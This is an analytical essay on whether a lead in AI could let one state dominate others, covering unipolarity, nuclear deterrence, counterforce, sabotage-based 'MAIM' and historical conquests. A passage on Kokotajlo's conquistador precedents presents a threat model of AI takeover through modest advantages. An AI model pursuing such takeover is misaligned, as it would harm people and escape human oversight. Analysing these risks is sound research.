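The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States far stronger than any other country and began the only unipolar period in the history of the global system. Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, recalls that he and Waltz had expected it to end quickly because American dominance would lead new great powers to rise. Some governments disliked it. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that France's whole foreign policy aimed at a world of several poles. But France remained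 an American ally, and no great-power coalition formed against the United States.

Some scholars answered that states were engaged in "soft balancing", which means obstructing the leader through diplomacy and similar methods without arming or allying against it. Kaufman and colleagues report that critics replied that this stretches the concept to cover ordinary diplomatic friction. The critics have a point, because if every disagreement with Washington counts as balancing, almost no behaviour could show that balancing had failed.

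The weak response shows that a very large lead need not provoke a coalition, at least for a decade or two. It doesn't show why, and the possible explanations have different implications for AI. Brooks and Wohlforth have argued that the United States was too far ahead for others to balance effectively. If so, a state with a large enough lead in AI might also be safe from coalitions. Levy and Thompson would say that the United States was a sea power and threatened no other great power's territory, in which case much depends on what an AI leader does with its lead. Nuclear weapons may also have made the other major states feel secure, but that explanation applies to AI only if AI leaves their deterrents intact.

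One case is not enough to separate these explanations. The United States never tried to take control of Russia's or China's foreign policy, so the most important question, how they would have responded, remains open. The United States could not even persuade France and Germany to support the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The period was unipolar, but the United States did not have hegemony over the other major powers.

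The absence of hegemony since 1991 is weak evidence that unipolar states no longer become hegemons. In Wilkinson's East Asian series, 29% of the 25-year steps that began in unipolarity ended in hegemony or empire. At that rate, a unipolar system has about a 62% chance of going 35 years without such a change. If the modern rate is only 5% per 25 years, the chance is 93%. So even if unipolarity has lasted since 1991, the absence of hegemony is only one and a half times as likely under the lower rate as under the East Asian one.

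### Is the system still unipolar?

Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argued that American preponderance could last in a nuclear world if the United States stayed militarily engaged and accommodated China's economic growth. He also argued that it would bring frequent wars. Michael Beckley, reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), doubted that a growing China would be content with nuclear deterrence and prosperity. China had raised its defence budget by 170% in a decade, while keeping it at about 2% of its economy, and had occupied disputed features in the South China Sea. Monteiro treated such moves as regional because they did not enable China to project power globally. Beckley replied that regional dominance would make global reach easier to acquire, and noted that the United States had pushed other great powers out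 of the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century while spending only 1% of GDP on defence.

By 2023 scholars were arguing about whether unipolarity had already ended. Brooks and Wohlforth say it has not, citing the lack of balancing, the gap in overall capabilities, and an American lead in technology that China would struggle to close. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson rejects their argument in *The End of the American Era*. He accepts that the United States is still the strongest state, but says a great power has never needed to be the leader's equal. Austria-Hungary counted as one in 1914 although it was much weaker than Germany, and the Soviet Union counted as one throughout the Cold War although it never matched American technology.

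On this view, China only has to produce "good enough" technology in sufficient quantity. It had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips. Shifrinson also finds evidence of balancing in American behaviour. US officials worry that they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and they are recruiting India and Japan to help against China, which a state that faced no other great power would have little need to do.

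Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Scholars who define polarity by the ability to sustain large forces anywhere in the world tend to call the system unipolar, because only the United States can do this. In the journal *International Security*, Jennifer Lind compared China with past great powers and concluded that the system is bipolar. Emma Ashford's 2025 book *First Among Equals* describes an emerging multipolar world in which the United States is the strongest of several powers. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in January 2025 that unipolarity had been an anomaly produced by the end of the Cold War.

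Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2007 that nobody knew what sort of balance would exist in 20 or 50 years. Almost 20 years later, scholars disagree about what sort of balance exists now.

China's rise may not be evidence of balancing. Its economy grew largely through trade with the United States and its allies, and it would probably have wanted to grow richer whatever the distribution of power. Waltz's prediction that unipolarity would not last may therefore come true without confirming his explanation. Similarly, balance returned in the Near East even though coalitions had failed.

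### Nationalism, organisations and trade

Nationalism is one of several other features of the modern world that have no close premodern equivalent. Ancient peoples had strong local loyalties, but nationalism adds the belief that a whole population should govern itself, and mass schooling and the press spread that belief to almost everyone. This has made foreign rule much harder to sustain. The European empires broke up in the decades after 1945, and the United Nations grew from 51 members to 193, largely because former colonies joined. The Soviet Union and later the United States failed to keep a friendly government in power in Afghanistan.

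This counts heavily against universal empire but less against hegemony, because a hegemon can leave a national government in place and control only its foreign policy, as the Soviet Union did in much of Eastern Europe. A ruthless occupier can also extract a great deal from a modern society, as Germany did from occupied France. Nationalism helps the leading state as well as its victims, since a government can raise larger armies from citizens who identify with the state.

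International organisations give weaker states a place to coordinate and help establish that conquest is illegitimate. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations Security Council authorised the coalition that drove it out. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself, as Russia did after invading Ukraine in 2022. So these organisations are much better at restraining a state like Iraq than a potential hegemon. Levy and Thompson note that leading sea powers have also created international regimes to protect their own position. An AI leader with enough influence over such bodies could use them to prolong its advantage.

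Premodern states traded too, but they seldom depended on one another for the parts of a single product. Modern trade gives the leader's partners a reason not to oppose it and lets the leader punish them without fighting. But trade also spreads technology to rivals and makes the leader vulnerable to losing foreign supplies. Taiwan has long made most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has for years been the only commercial supplier of the machines needed to print their finest circuits. An American lead in AI therefore depends partly on foreign firms, whose governments could withhold support if they came to fear that lead.

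## Do nuclear weapons make the older record irrelevant?

Before 1945, a conqueror who had destroyed an enemy's armies could assume that the enemy would do him little further harm. When Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, the defeated kings could not strike back at Qin's own cities, and the rebels who burned its capital 15 years later came from inside the empire. A nuclear-armed state can lose every battle and still destroy the victor's cities within an hour. No premodern state had this ability, so the old record of conquest may be a poor guide to what a strong state can do to a nuclear-armed one.

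Whether nuclear weapons make the older record irrelevant depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, underground silos and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move around, and Britain relies entirely on submarines. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that fails to destroy even one may lose most of its large cities.

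### The theory of the nuclear revolution

The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the best-known version of this argument in the 1980s. As *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (2021) summarises his theory, war between states that can both retaliate makes little sense and would start only if one side became convinced that the other was about to strike. According to Avey's *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), the theory also predicts that mutual deterrence will reduce the pressure on states to compete. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations recalls that Waltz was more confident, arguing that "more may be better" when nuclear weapons spread because the prospect of mutual destruction would stabilise every rivalry.

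Retaliation does not have to be certain for the argument to work. If V is the value of a conquest to the attacker, C is the cost of a retaliatory strike and p is the chance that one gets through, attacking is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)V > pC.

If losing several cities is 100 times as bad as the conquest is good, p has to be below about 1%. For this reason, some optimists hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes this view. The attacker's wealth and army size are not in the inequality, so they matter only if they help it lower p.

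The inequality leaves out whether the victim would carry out its threat, knowing that the attacker could strike again. A threat of nuclear war is fairly believable from a government facing an invasion that would end its rule, because it has little left to lose, but not from a government in a dispute over fishing rights. Political scientist James Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

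West Berlin is the standard example. It lay deep inside Soviet-controlled territory, and American presidents knew they could not hold it with conventional forces. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* attributes its survival to the American threat to use nuclear weapons.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and 7% of the United States'. He argues that in a pre-nuclear world it would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. But North Korea had China's protection and artillery that threatened Seoul, and it survived without a bomb from the 1953 armistice until its first nuclear test in 2006. Although North Korea illustrates the theory well, it is therefore a poor test of it.

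### Five hundred state-years without a conquest

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine nuclear-armed states. Nobody has conquered any of them. The table shows how long each has had nuclear weapons.

| State | Start of count | Years to 2026 |
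|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 77 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 74 |
| France | 1960 | 66 |
| China | 1964 | 62 |
| Israel | about 1967 | 59 |
| India | 1998 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 |
| Total | | 495 |

The total depends a little on the dates. Counting India from 1974, when it first exploded a nuclear device, would add 24 years. South Africa had a few bombs for about a decade before dismantling them.

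When an event has never happened in n independent trials, statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how common it could still be. If the chance of conquest is p in each state-year, the chance of seeing none in n state-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. For 495 state-years without a conquest, the upper bound is about 0.6% a year, or 11% over 20 years for any one state.

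Even at face value, that bound is loose. At 0.6% a year per state, the chance that at least one of the nine states would fall in the next 20 years is 66%.

The state-years are not independent either. All nine arsenals existed in the same world, and for most of the period their owners' safety depended on restraint between Washington and Moscow. In the extreme case, where all nine shared a single fate, the record would count as only 81 years of observation, and the bound would rise to 3.7% a year.

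A more serious difficulty is that conquest has been rare for all states since 1945. United Nations members without nuclear weapons have accumulated roughly 11,500 state-years. If we assume, generously, that foreign armies permanently conquered ten of them, the same rate would produce an expected 0.4 conquests in the 495 state-years of nuclear-armed states, with about a 65% chance of none. The absence of conquests among nuclear-armed states would therefore not surprise a forecaster who thought nuclear weapons made no difference.

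Nuclear weapons look more important when the comparison is limited to great powers. Between 1940 and 1945, foreign armies occupied all or most of France, Italy, Germany and Japan, and no great power has been occupied on that scale since. But all four occupations resulted from the same war, and in the 125 years before it, great powers lost many battles and provinces without losing their independence.

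Few governments have tried to conquer a nuclear power. Successful deterrence would explain this, but so would a lack of interest in conquering one. The United States, Britain and France account for 221 of the state-years, and none of them was a likely victim, because oceans protect the United States and the other two have powerful allies. The attacks on nuclear powers had limited aims. Egypt and Syria tried to recover occupied land from Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at their bases, although Moscow had long warned that such an attack could provoke a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats that raid as part of a wider failure of deterrence. The raid is good evidence that nuclear weapons don't prevent limited attacks, but Ukraine was not trying to conquer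 Russia.

The case for expecting that a nuclear power won't be conquered therefore rests more on the reasoning about retaliation than on the count of 495 state-years without a conquest. If that reasoning stopped applying, the count would offer little reassurance.

### The argument that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the reasoning is already weaker than most people assume. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces their challenge to a 2006 article, "The End of MAD?" MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The article modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found a good chance of destroying Russia's entire long-range arsenal. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press wrote that technology had dramatically improved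 counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

States have mainly protected their nuclear weapons by keeping them in hardened sites, such as concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber argues in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate missiles have made hardening less effective and that better remote sensing has made weapons easier to find. He and Press estimated in a 2017 article of the same name that an American land-based missile had a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%.

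If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the expected number of surviving silos falls from 42 to 14 with the land-based missiles and from 166 to 8 with the submarine-launched ones. Lieber and Press argued that quickly replacing missiles that fail could reduce the number further. Even eight surviving missiles could kill millions of people.

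Silos are also the easier targets because they don't move. If a state has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance against each launcher. The calculation again assumes that the outcomes are independent, but one breakthrough might expose every launcher of one type, or an undetected decoy program might protect them all.

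Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for saying that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. This objection is important if another state leads in AI, because American submarines could still retaliate against it. If the United States leads, what matters is whether Russian and Chinese forces are safe, and the safety of American submarines doesn't show that they are.

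Lieber also uses counterforce to explain why nuclear rivals kept competing when Jervis's theory suggested they could relax. That competition is only indirect evidence that arsenals are vulnerable, because governments may spend heavily on a capability they never achieve, or try to limit the damage in a war they hope to avoid.

### Could AI bring back premodern conditions?

The sharpest recent argument is about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which more accurate missiles and satellites have not done. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would break the system of deterrence that had prevented war between superpowers. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani took up the question in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured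 Destruction?", and explained their answer at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways a state could escape retaliation. It could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons in what strategists call a splendid first strike, disable the networks through which leaders order a launch, or build defences able to stop any surviving weapons. AI might help with each, since all three involve extracting a faint signal from large amounts of data, but they doubt it would be enough to prevent retaliation.

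Submarines are hard to find because they are small and quiet, and the ocean is enormous and increasingly noisy. Mobile launchers are easier for AI to find, because it can search the imagery that states already collect but their analysts can't get through. The launchers' owner can respond cheaply, though, with decoys, netting or faster vehicles. Command networks have backups, and Britain's submarine commanders carry sealed instructions in case their government no longer exists. Missile defence is probably the most expensive of the three routes. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

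Fearon reaches much the same conclusion with a more general argument. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it. A computer model might estimate a 99% chance of success, but a president would have no earlier attempts to check that estimate against. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, adds that AI can help the defender deceive the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this as the main alternative to the view that AI will make the battlefield transparent.

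SIPRI's researchers are more worried, warning that autonomous systems able to attack nuclear forces could threaten second-strike capability even if the nuclear weapons themselves contain no AI (SIPRI 2025). Su and colleagues find the same fear in several countries. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, argued that the United States should consider truck-mounted missiles in case its submarines become easier to find. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing report Chinese and Russian concern that American technology will eventually track their mobile launchers. These documents are good evidence of what governments and their advisers fear but weaker evidence that the fears will come true, and a weapons laboratory has some interest in new weapons.

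*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that a state leading in AI could disarm a nuclear rival. Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the leading state's military hardware costs tenfold, allowing it to afford surveillance satellites, underwater drones and interceptors on a scale its rivals could not match.

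Pimpale's central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the arms race. In his example, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, so the advantage shifts to the defender. That requires a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. The rival could also still add cheap decoys.

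Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration takes 21% or 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the remaining costs, which include materials and physical labour, would also have to drop by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect part of this drop. For example, the price of many satellite components mostly reflects design and testing. Still, the accounts are better evidence for a large reduction than for a tenfold one.

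Speed is a greater problem for the optimists than cost. Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely heavily on countermeasures, but a state needs time to notice a threat and respond to it. They point out that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Rivals could see a leader filling the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice if it suddenly became much better at analysing data it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their conclusion might change if AI capabilities jumped within months.

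They also describe a disagreement about how complete a disarming strike has to be. A strike that destroyed 90% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 60 warheads. Most academic theorists would call that a catastrophe for the attacker, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who agreed with that policy might take risks that Jervis would have considered irrational, or at least make threats that a rival found more credible.

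Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if such a strike remained impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike can build more missiles or prepare to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. Either step makes its arsenal harder to destroy, but launch on warning also increases the danger of a false alarm. During the fighting of May 2025, an Indian cruise missile hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his government had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

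A bid for hegemony that frightened a nuclear power into launching its missiles could ruin every leading state at once. This outcome has no counterpart in the older record, where bids ended in dominance or in some kind of balance. A low chance of AI dominance therefore doesn't imply a high chance of a stable balance.

If AI did remove a rival's second-strike capability, past bids for hegemony would become relevant again. But while Qin could defeat its rivals one at a time, a state that disarmed one nuclear power would give the others an urgent warning, and it would have to disarm them too before it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. An American leader would also have to consider Britain and France, which might not remain allies of a state trying to control the world.

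### Sabotage as a new form of balancing

Rivals may not wait to find out whether their arsenals are still safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that they would sabotage a bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

The argument is that rivals would have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The state might use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or threaten other targets. Since large data centres are hard to protect, a state would expect its project to fail and so would not attempt to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default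 regime because it needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of balancing in which states use sabotage rather than arming, forming alliances or copying the leader. Coalitions against past hegemons often formed late or not at all. Sabotage needs no coalition if one capable rival can do it alone, and it takes place before the leader has gained its full advantage.

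The historical precedents for sabotaging a rival's programme are less encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's. The United States did not carry out those plans, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In June 2025 the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Iran and the China of the early 1960s could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas both of today's leading AI powers can. Second-strike capability thus protects a leader's data centres from open attack much as it protects a weaker state from invasion.

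That makes MAIM depend on covert sabotage, which may not keep working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), though generally favourable to deterrence, warns that better surveillance and security could make AI projects very resistant to sabotage. Only the threat of missile attack would then remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

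Seeing enough of a rival's AI project may be the harder requirement. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act while a project is under way, before anyone knows how capable the finished system will be. Most large data centres also run ordinary commercial services. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and suggest inspections, remote sites for data centres and an agreed ladder of escalation. These measures might work, but they would require much cooperation from states that are preparing to sabotage one another.

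MAIM is also in tension with the case for nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that an AI leader still could not conquer or seriously coerce a nuclear power, nuclear-armed rivals have much less reason to risk war by attacking the leader's data centres. A government has the strongest motive for sabotage when its second-strike forces look vulnerable, or when it believes they soon will be.

### Dominance without conquest

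Nuclear deterrence leaves many states unprotected. The nine nuclear-armed states contain nearly half of the world's people, but more than 180 other states have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, and West Berlin shows that such a guarantee can work. The rest are about as exposed to a much stronger state as earlier states were, apart from the protection of nationalism and modern norms against conquest. A leading state could control the foreign policy of most of them, and so be a hegemon in the historical sense, while leaving every nuclear power alone.

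Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a similar possibility by distinguishing a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries without disabling their deterrents. They suggest that a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, might be enough for subnuclear dominance.

Nuclear-armed states would be harder to dominate in this way. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but have been unable to make it give up its weapons. Sanctions and cyberattacks have a poor record of forcing nuclear powers to concede on questions they consider vital. A state that leads in AI might have far stronger tools, but its target could respond to an intolerable demand by raising the risk of nuclear war.

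Nuclear threats are much less useful against gradual domination, as when a government keeps adjusting its foreign policy to keep access to another state's AI, because a nuclear threat wouldn't be believable at any single step. Fearon thinks AI is more likely to damage states through propaganda that destroys trust within a society than through conquest, and missiles don't defend against that either. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it lost its hegemony over Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke apart two years later without being invaded.

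## Are earlier technological leads a better guide?

The counts of state systems don't record why one state pulled ahead. A forecaster who thinks technology will matter most in the AI case can instead count past states with a large technological lead and check whether each went on to control the societies it was ahead of. This reference class keeps the feature that makes AI worrying and ignores most others, such as the century or the number of great powers. But no standard list of such leads exists. Wilkinson coded every date in his series whether or not anything happened, whereas people who argue from technological leads usually pick a few famous ones, most often European conquest after 1500, British industry in the nineteenth century and the American atomic bomb.

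### A few hundred Spaniards and their allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later proposed dropping the phrase "outside view", used three early sixteenth-century conquests in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) to argue against the view that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and brought it down. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, which gave a small, distant kingdom a hold on Indian Ocean trade.

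Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that experience and cunning explain the rest. Pizarro consulted Cortés and copied his trick of seizing the emperor, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' fate. Luck is also a poor explanation for three such conquests within about 25 years by men from the same peninsula. Kokotajlo concludes that modest advantages in technology and strategy can be enough. His subject was takeover by AI itself, but a state with an AI lead would start with far more resources than Pizarro had.

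The force that attacked Tenochtitlan was much larger than the number of Spaniards suggests. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards made the final assault alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards were roughly 1% of the army. The archaeologist Carballo (2021) argues in *Native conquistadors* that the conquest would have been impossible without these allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They also fought the Spaniards when the two first met in September 1519, and joined them only afterward.

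In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Hoffman (2015) replies that the allies' decision is evidence of how powerful Spanish technology was. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, and its enemies could not take it by themselves. Cortés had thirteen armed galleys built some fifty miles away, carried across rugged country in pieces and reassembled at the lakeside. The galleys drove off the Aztec canoes, protected the troops on the causeways and cut off the city's food. Spanish weapons could open a gap in the Aztec lines, and the allies had the numbers to exploit it.

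Both accounts can be true, because neither the Spaniards nor the Tlaxcaltecs had been able to win alone. By balancing against the hegemon they knew, the Tlaxcaltecs helped a more dangerous newcomer replace it. Carballo adds that Spain's allies wrongly expected looser control than the direct rule Spain later imposed, because Mesoamerican empires usually taxed their subjects without trying to run their politics. A state with a lead in AI might likewise gain control by joining other countries' quarrels, with the help of governments that underestimated it.

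Peru is a better case for Kokotajlo. Pizarro had no native allies when he captured the emperor Atahualpa by ambushing his bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men, though a civil war among the Incas had only just ended. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, fewer than 200 Spaniards held Cuzco for a year against an army of more than 100,000, but Hoffman mentions in a note that the Spaniards had native help by then.

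### How much was disease?

Hoffman gives several reasons to doubt the common view that disease, rather than technology or skill, explains the conquest of the Aztecs. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler a few months before the siege, but it also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold out for three months. It probably had not reached the Incas before Pizarro did, although another epidemic may have killed their previous ruler. In Asia, where people had the same immunity as Europeans, disease gave the Portuguese no advantage.

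Hoffman also points out that Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have brought the same diseases to America, so disease can't explain why the conquerors were European. That answers his question well, but to use Mexico as a precedent for AI, a forecaster needs to know whether the technological lead would have been enough without the epidemic, and Hoffman's point doesn't help settle that.

In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down his expectations before reading a long history of both conquests, then scored them. He judged that without smallpox Cortés would still have had a better than 10% chance of succeeding, and possibly more than 50%, because he had already controlled Mexico for several months through its captive emperor. He ranked horses as the most useful Spanish technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and thought he might have ranked the galleys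 too low.

Recording the predictions first was good practice, but the book used to check them, by the nineteenth-century American historian William Prescott, was a poor test. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books that reject Prescott's picture of a few resourceful Europeans acting on a passive continent. Many historians now rely on sources in indigenous languages, and one of the books treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Kokotajlo kept his conclusion after reading more histories, but a story that began with the conquerors' own reports is likely to exaggerate what they achieved by themselves.

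### Did Europe have a military lead?

By Hoffman's figures, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, counting Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. He attributes this to gunpowder technology, which for him includes drill, supply and administration as well as guns, fortresses and armed ships. Gunpowder weapons came from China, and Chinese infantry used volley fire, in which rows of soldiers take turns shooting, about two centuries before Europeans did. Any explanation of European dominance therefore has to include why Europe overtook China.

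Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, answers with a model of war as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each ruler who takes part pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system, and then decides how much to spend on fighting. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the resources that the two of them spend. Raising a unit of resources has a political cost, c₁ for the first ruler and c₂ for the second, where c₂ is at least as high as c₁. Both rulers fight only if

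P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²,

and if they do, the resources they spend add up to P/(c₁ + c₂).

In Hoffman's model, two rulers with equal political costs fight whenever the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If the second ruler's political costs are three times as high, the prize must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost, or he stays out. Hoffman assumes that armies improved gunpowder technology mainly by using it. On that assumption, it advanced fastest where well-matched rulers could raise money easily and kept fighting over valuable prizes. This was true of Western Europe, where the major powers were at war 71% of the time between 1550 and 1600 and typically spent 40% to 80% of their budgets on the military. China often had no rival of similar strength, and early guns were of limited use against nomadic horsemen.

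The model weakens European conquest as a precedent for dominance by one state, because the rivalry that put Europeans ahead of other peoples also kept any one European state from getting far ahead of the others. Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands, France and Britain split the conquests and kept fighting one another, so no single state ever held the 84%. If competition over AI works the same way, the United States and China could both end up far ahead of everyone else without either being able to control the other.

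In *Empires of the weak* (2019), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman argues that there was no lead to explain, because Europeans had no general military superiority from the late fifteenth to the late eighteenth century. In his account, disease helped them in the Americas, while in Asia and Africa they deferred to strong rulers and commanded the sea largely because the land powers there took little interest in it. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the features historians use to define Europe's military revolution. Conquerors abroad often had a few hundred men, whereas kings in Europe fielded tens of thousands of drilled infantry.

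The Portuguese record fits Sharman's argument well. Albuquerque captured Malacca although the defenders outnumbered his men nearly twenty to one, and in 1568 his fortress there survived a siege by a force ten times the size of its garrison. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets beat Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. Portugal's gains in Asia were mostly ports, islands and payments from merchants. Other Europeans did no better for a long time. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor in the 1680s, it lost and had to ask for his pardon.

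Some of the disagreement comes from how "technology" is defined. Hoffman counts everything that made victory more likely as technology, which makes his thesis hard to refute. Sharman probably goes too far in the other direction. By the 1790s the East India Company collected more revenue than any Indian state. Its money and Britain's command of the sea were important in the 1799 conquest of Mysore, the strongest power in southern India, while steam and factory-made weapons played no part.

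Where people lacked horses, steel, guns and immunity to smallpox, small groups of Europeans and their allies overthrew empires within a few years. In Asia, where people had all of these, Europeans held little beyond the coasts and islands for about 250 years. The technological gap and the epidemics coincided, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even so, a lead in AI would resemble the Spanish lead only if the leader's rivals were as unprepared as the Incas.

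### Britain's century in front

Britain's industrial lead is a better test of what happens between states that know each other well. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 how world manufacturing was divided:

| Share of world manufacturing | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| United States | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
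| Germany | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |

In 1860 Britain had about 2% of the world's people but made roughly half of its iron. Britain's manufacturing output per person was about three times that of France or the United States and four times that of Germany. Its share of total world output was only around 9% in 1870, because most of the world's production was still agricultural.

Britain used this wealth to maintain the largest navy in the world, lend money abroad and expand an empire that covered nearly a quarter of the world's land by 1914. Steam-powered gunboats helped it force open Chinese ports in the war of 1839–42. Its rule in India owed less to industry, since the East India Company had taken control of Bengal after a battle in 1757.

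None of this gave Britain control over another great power. It fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s alongside France, which sent the larger army. In 1864 Prussia and Austria seized two duchies from Denmark despite British warnings. Britain had too few soldiers to stop them and did nothing. Within seven years Prussia had united Germany. We can't conclude that a more aggressive Britain would have failed, because its governments never tried to turn the industrial lead into conquest on the Continent. They spent comparatively little on the army and were generally content to trade.

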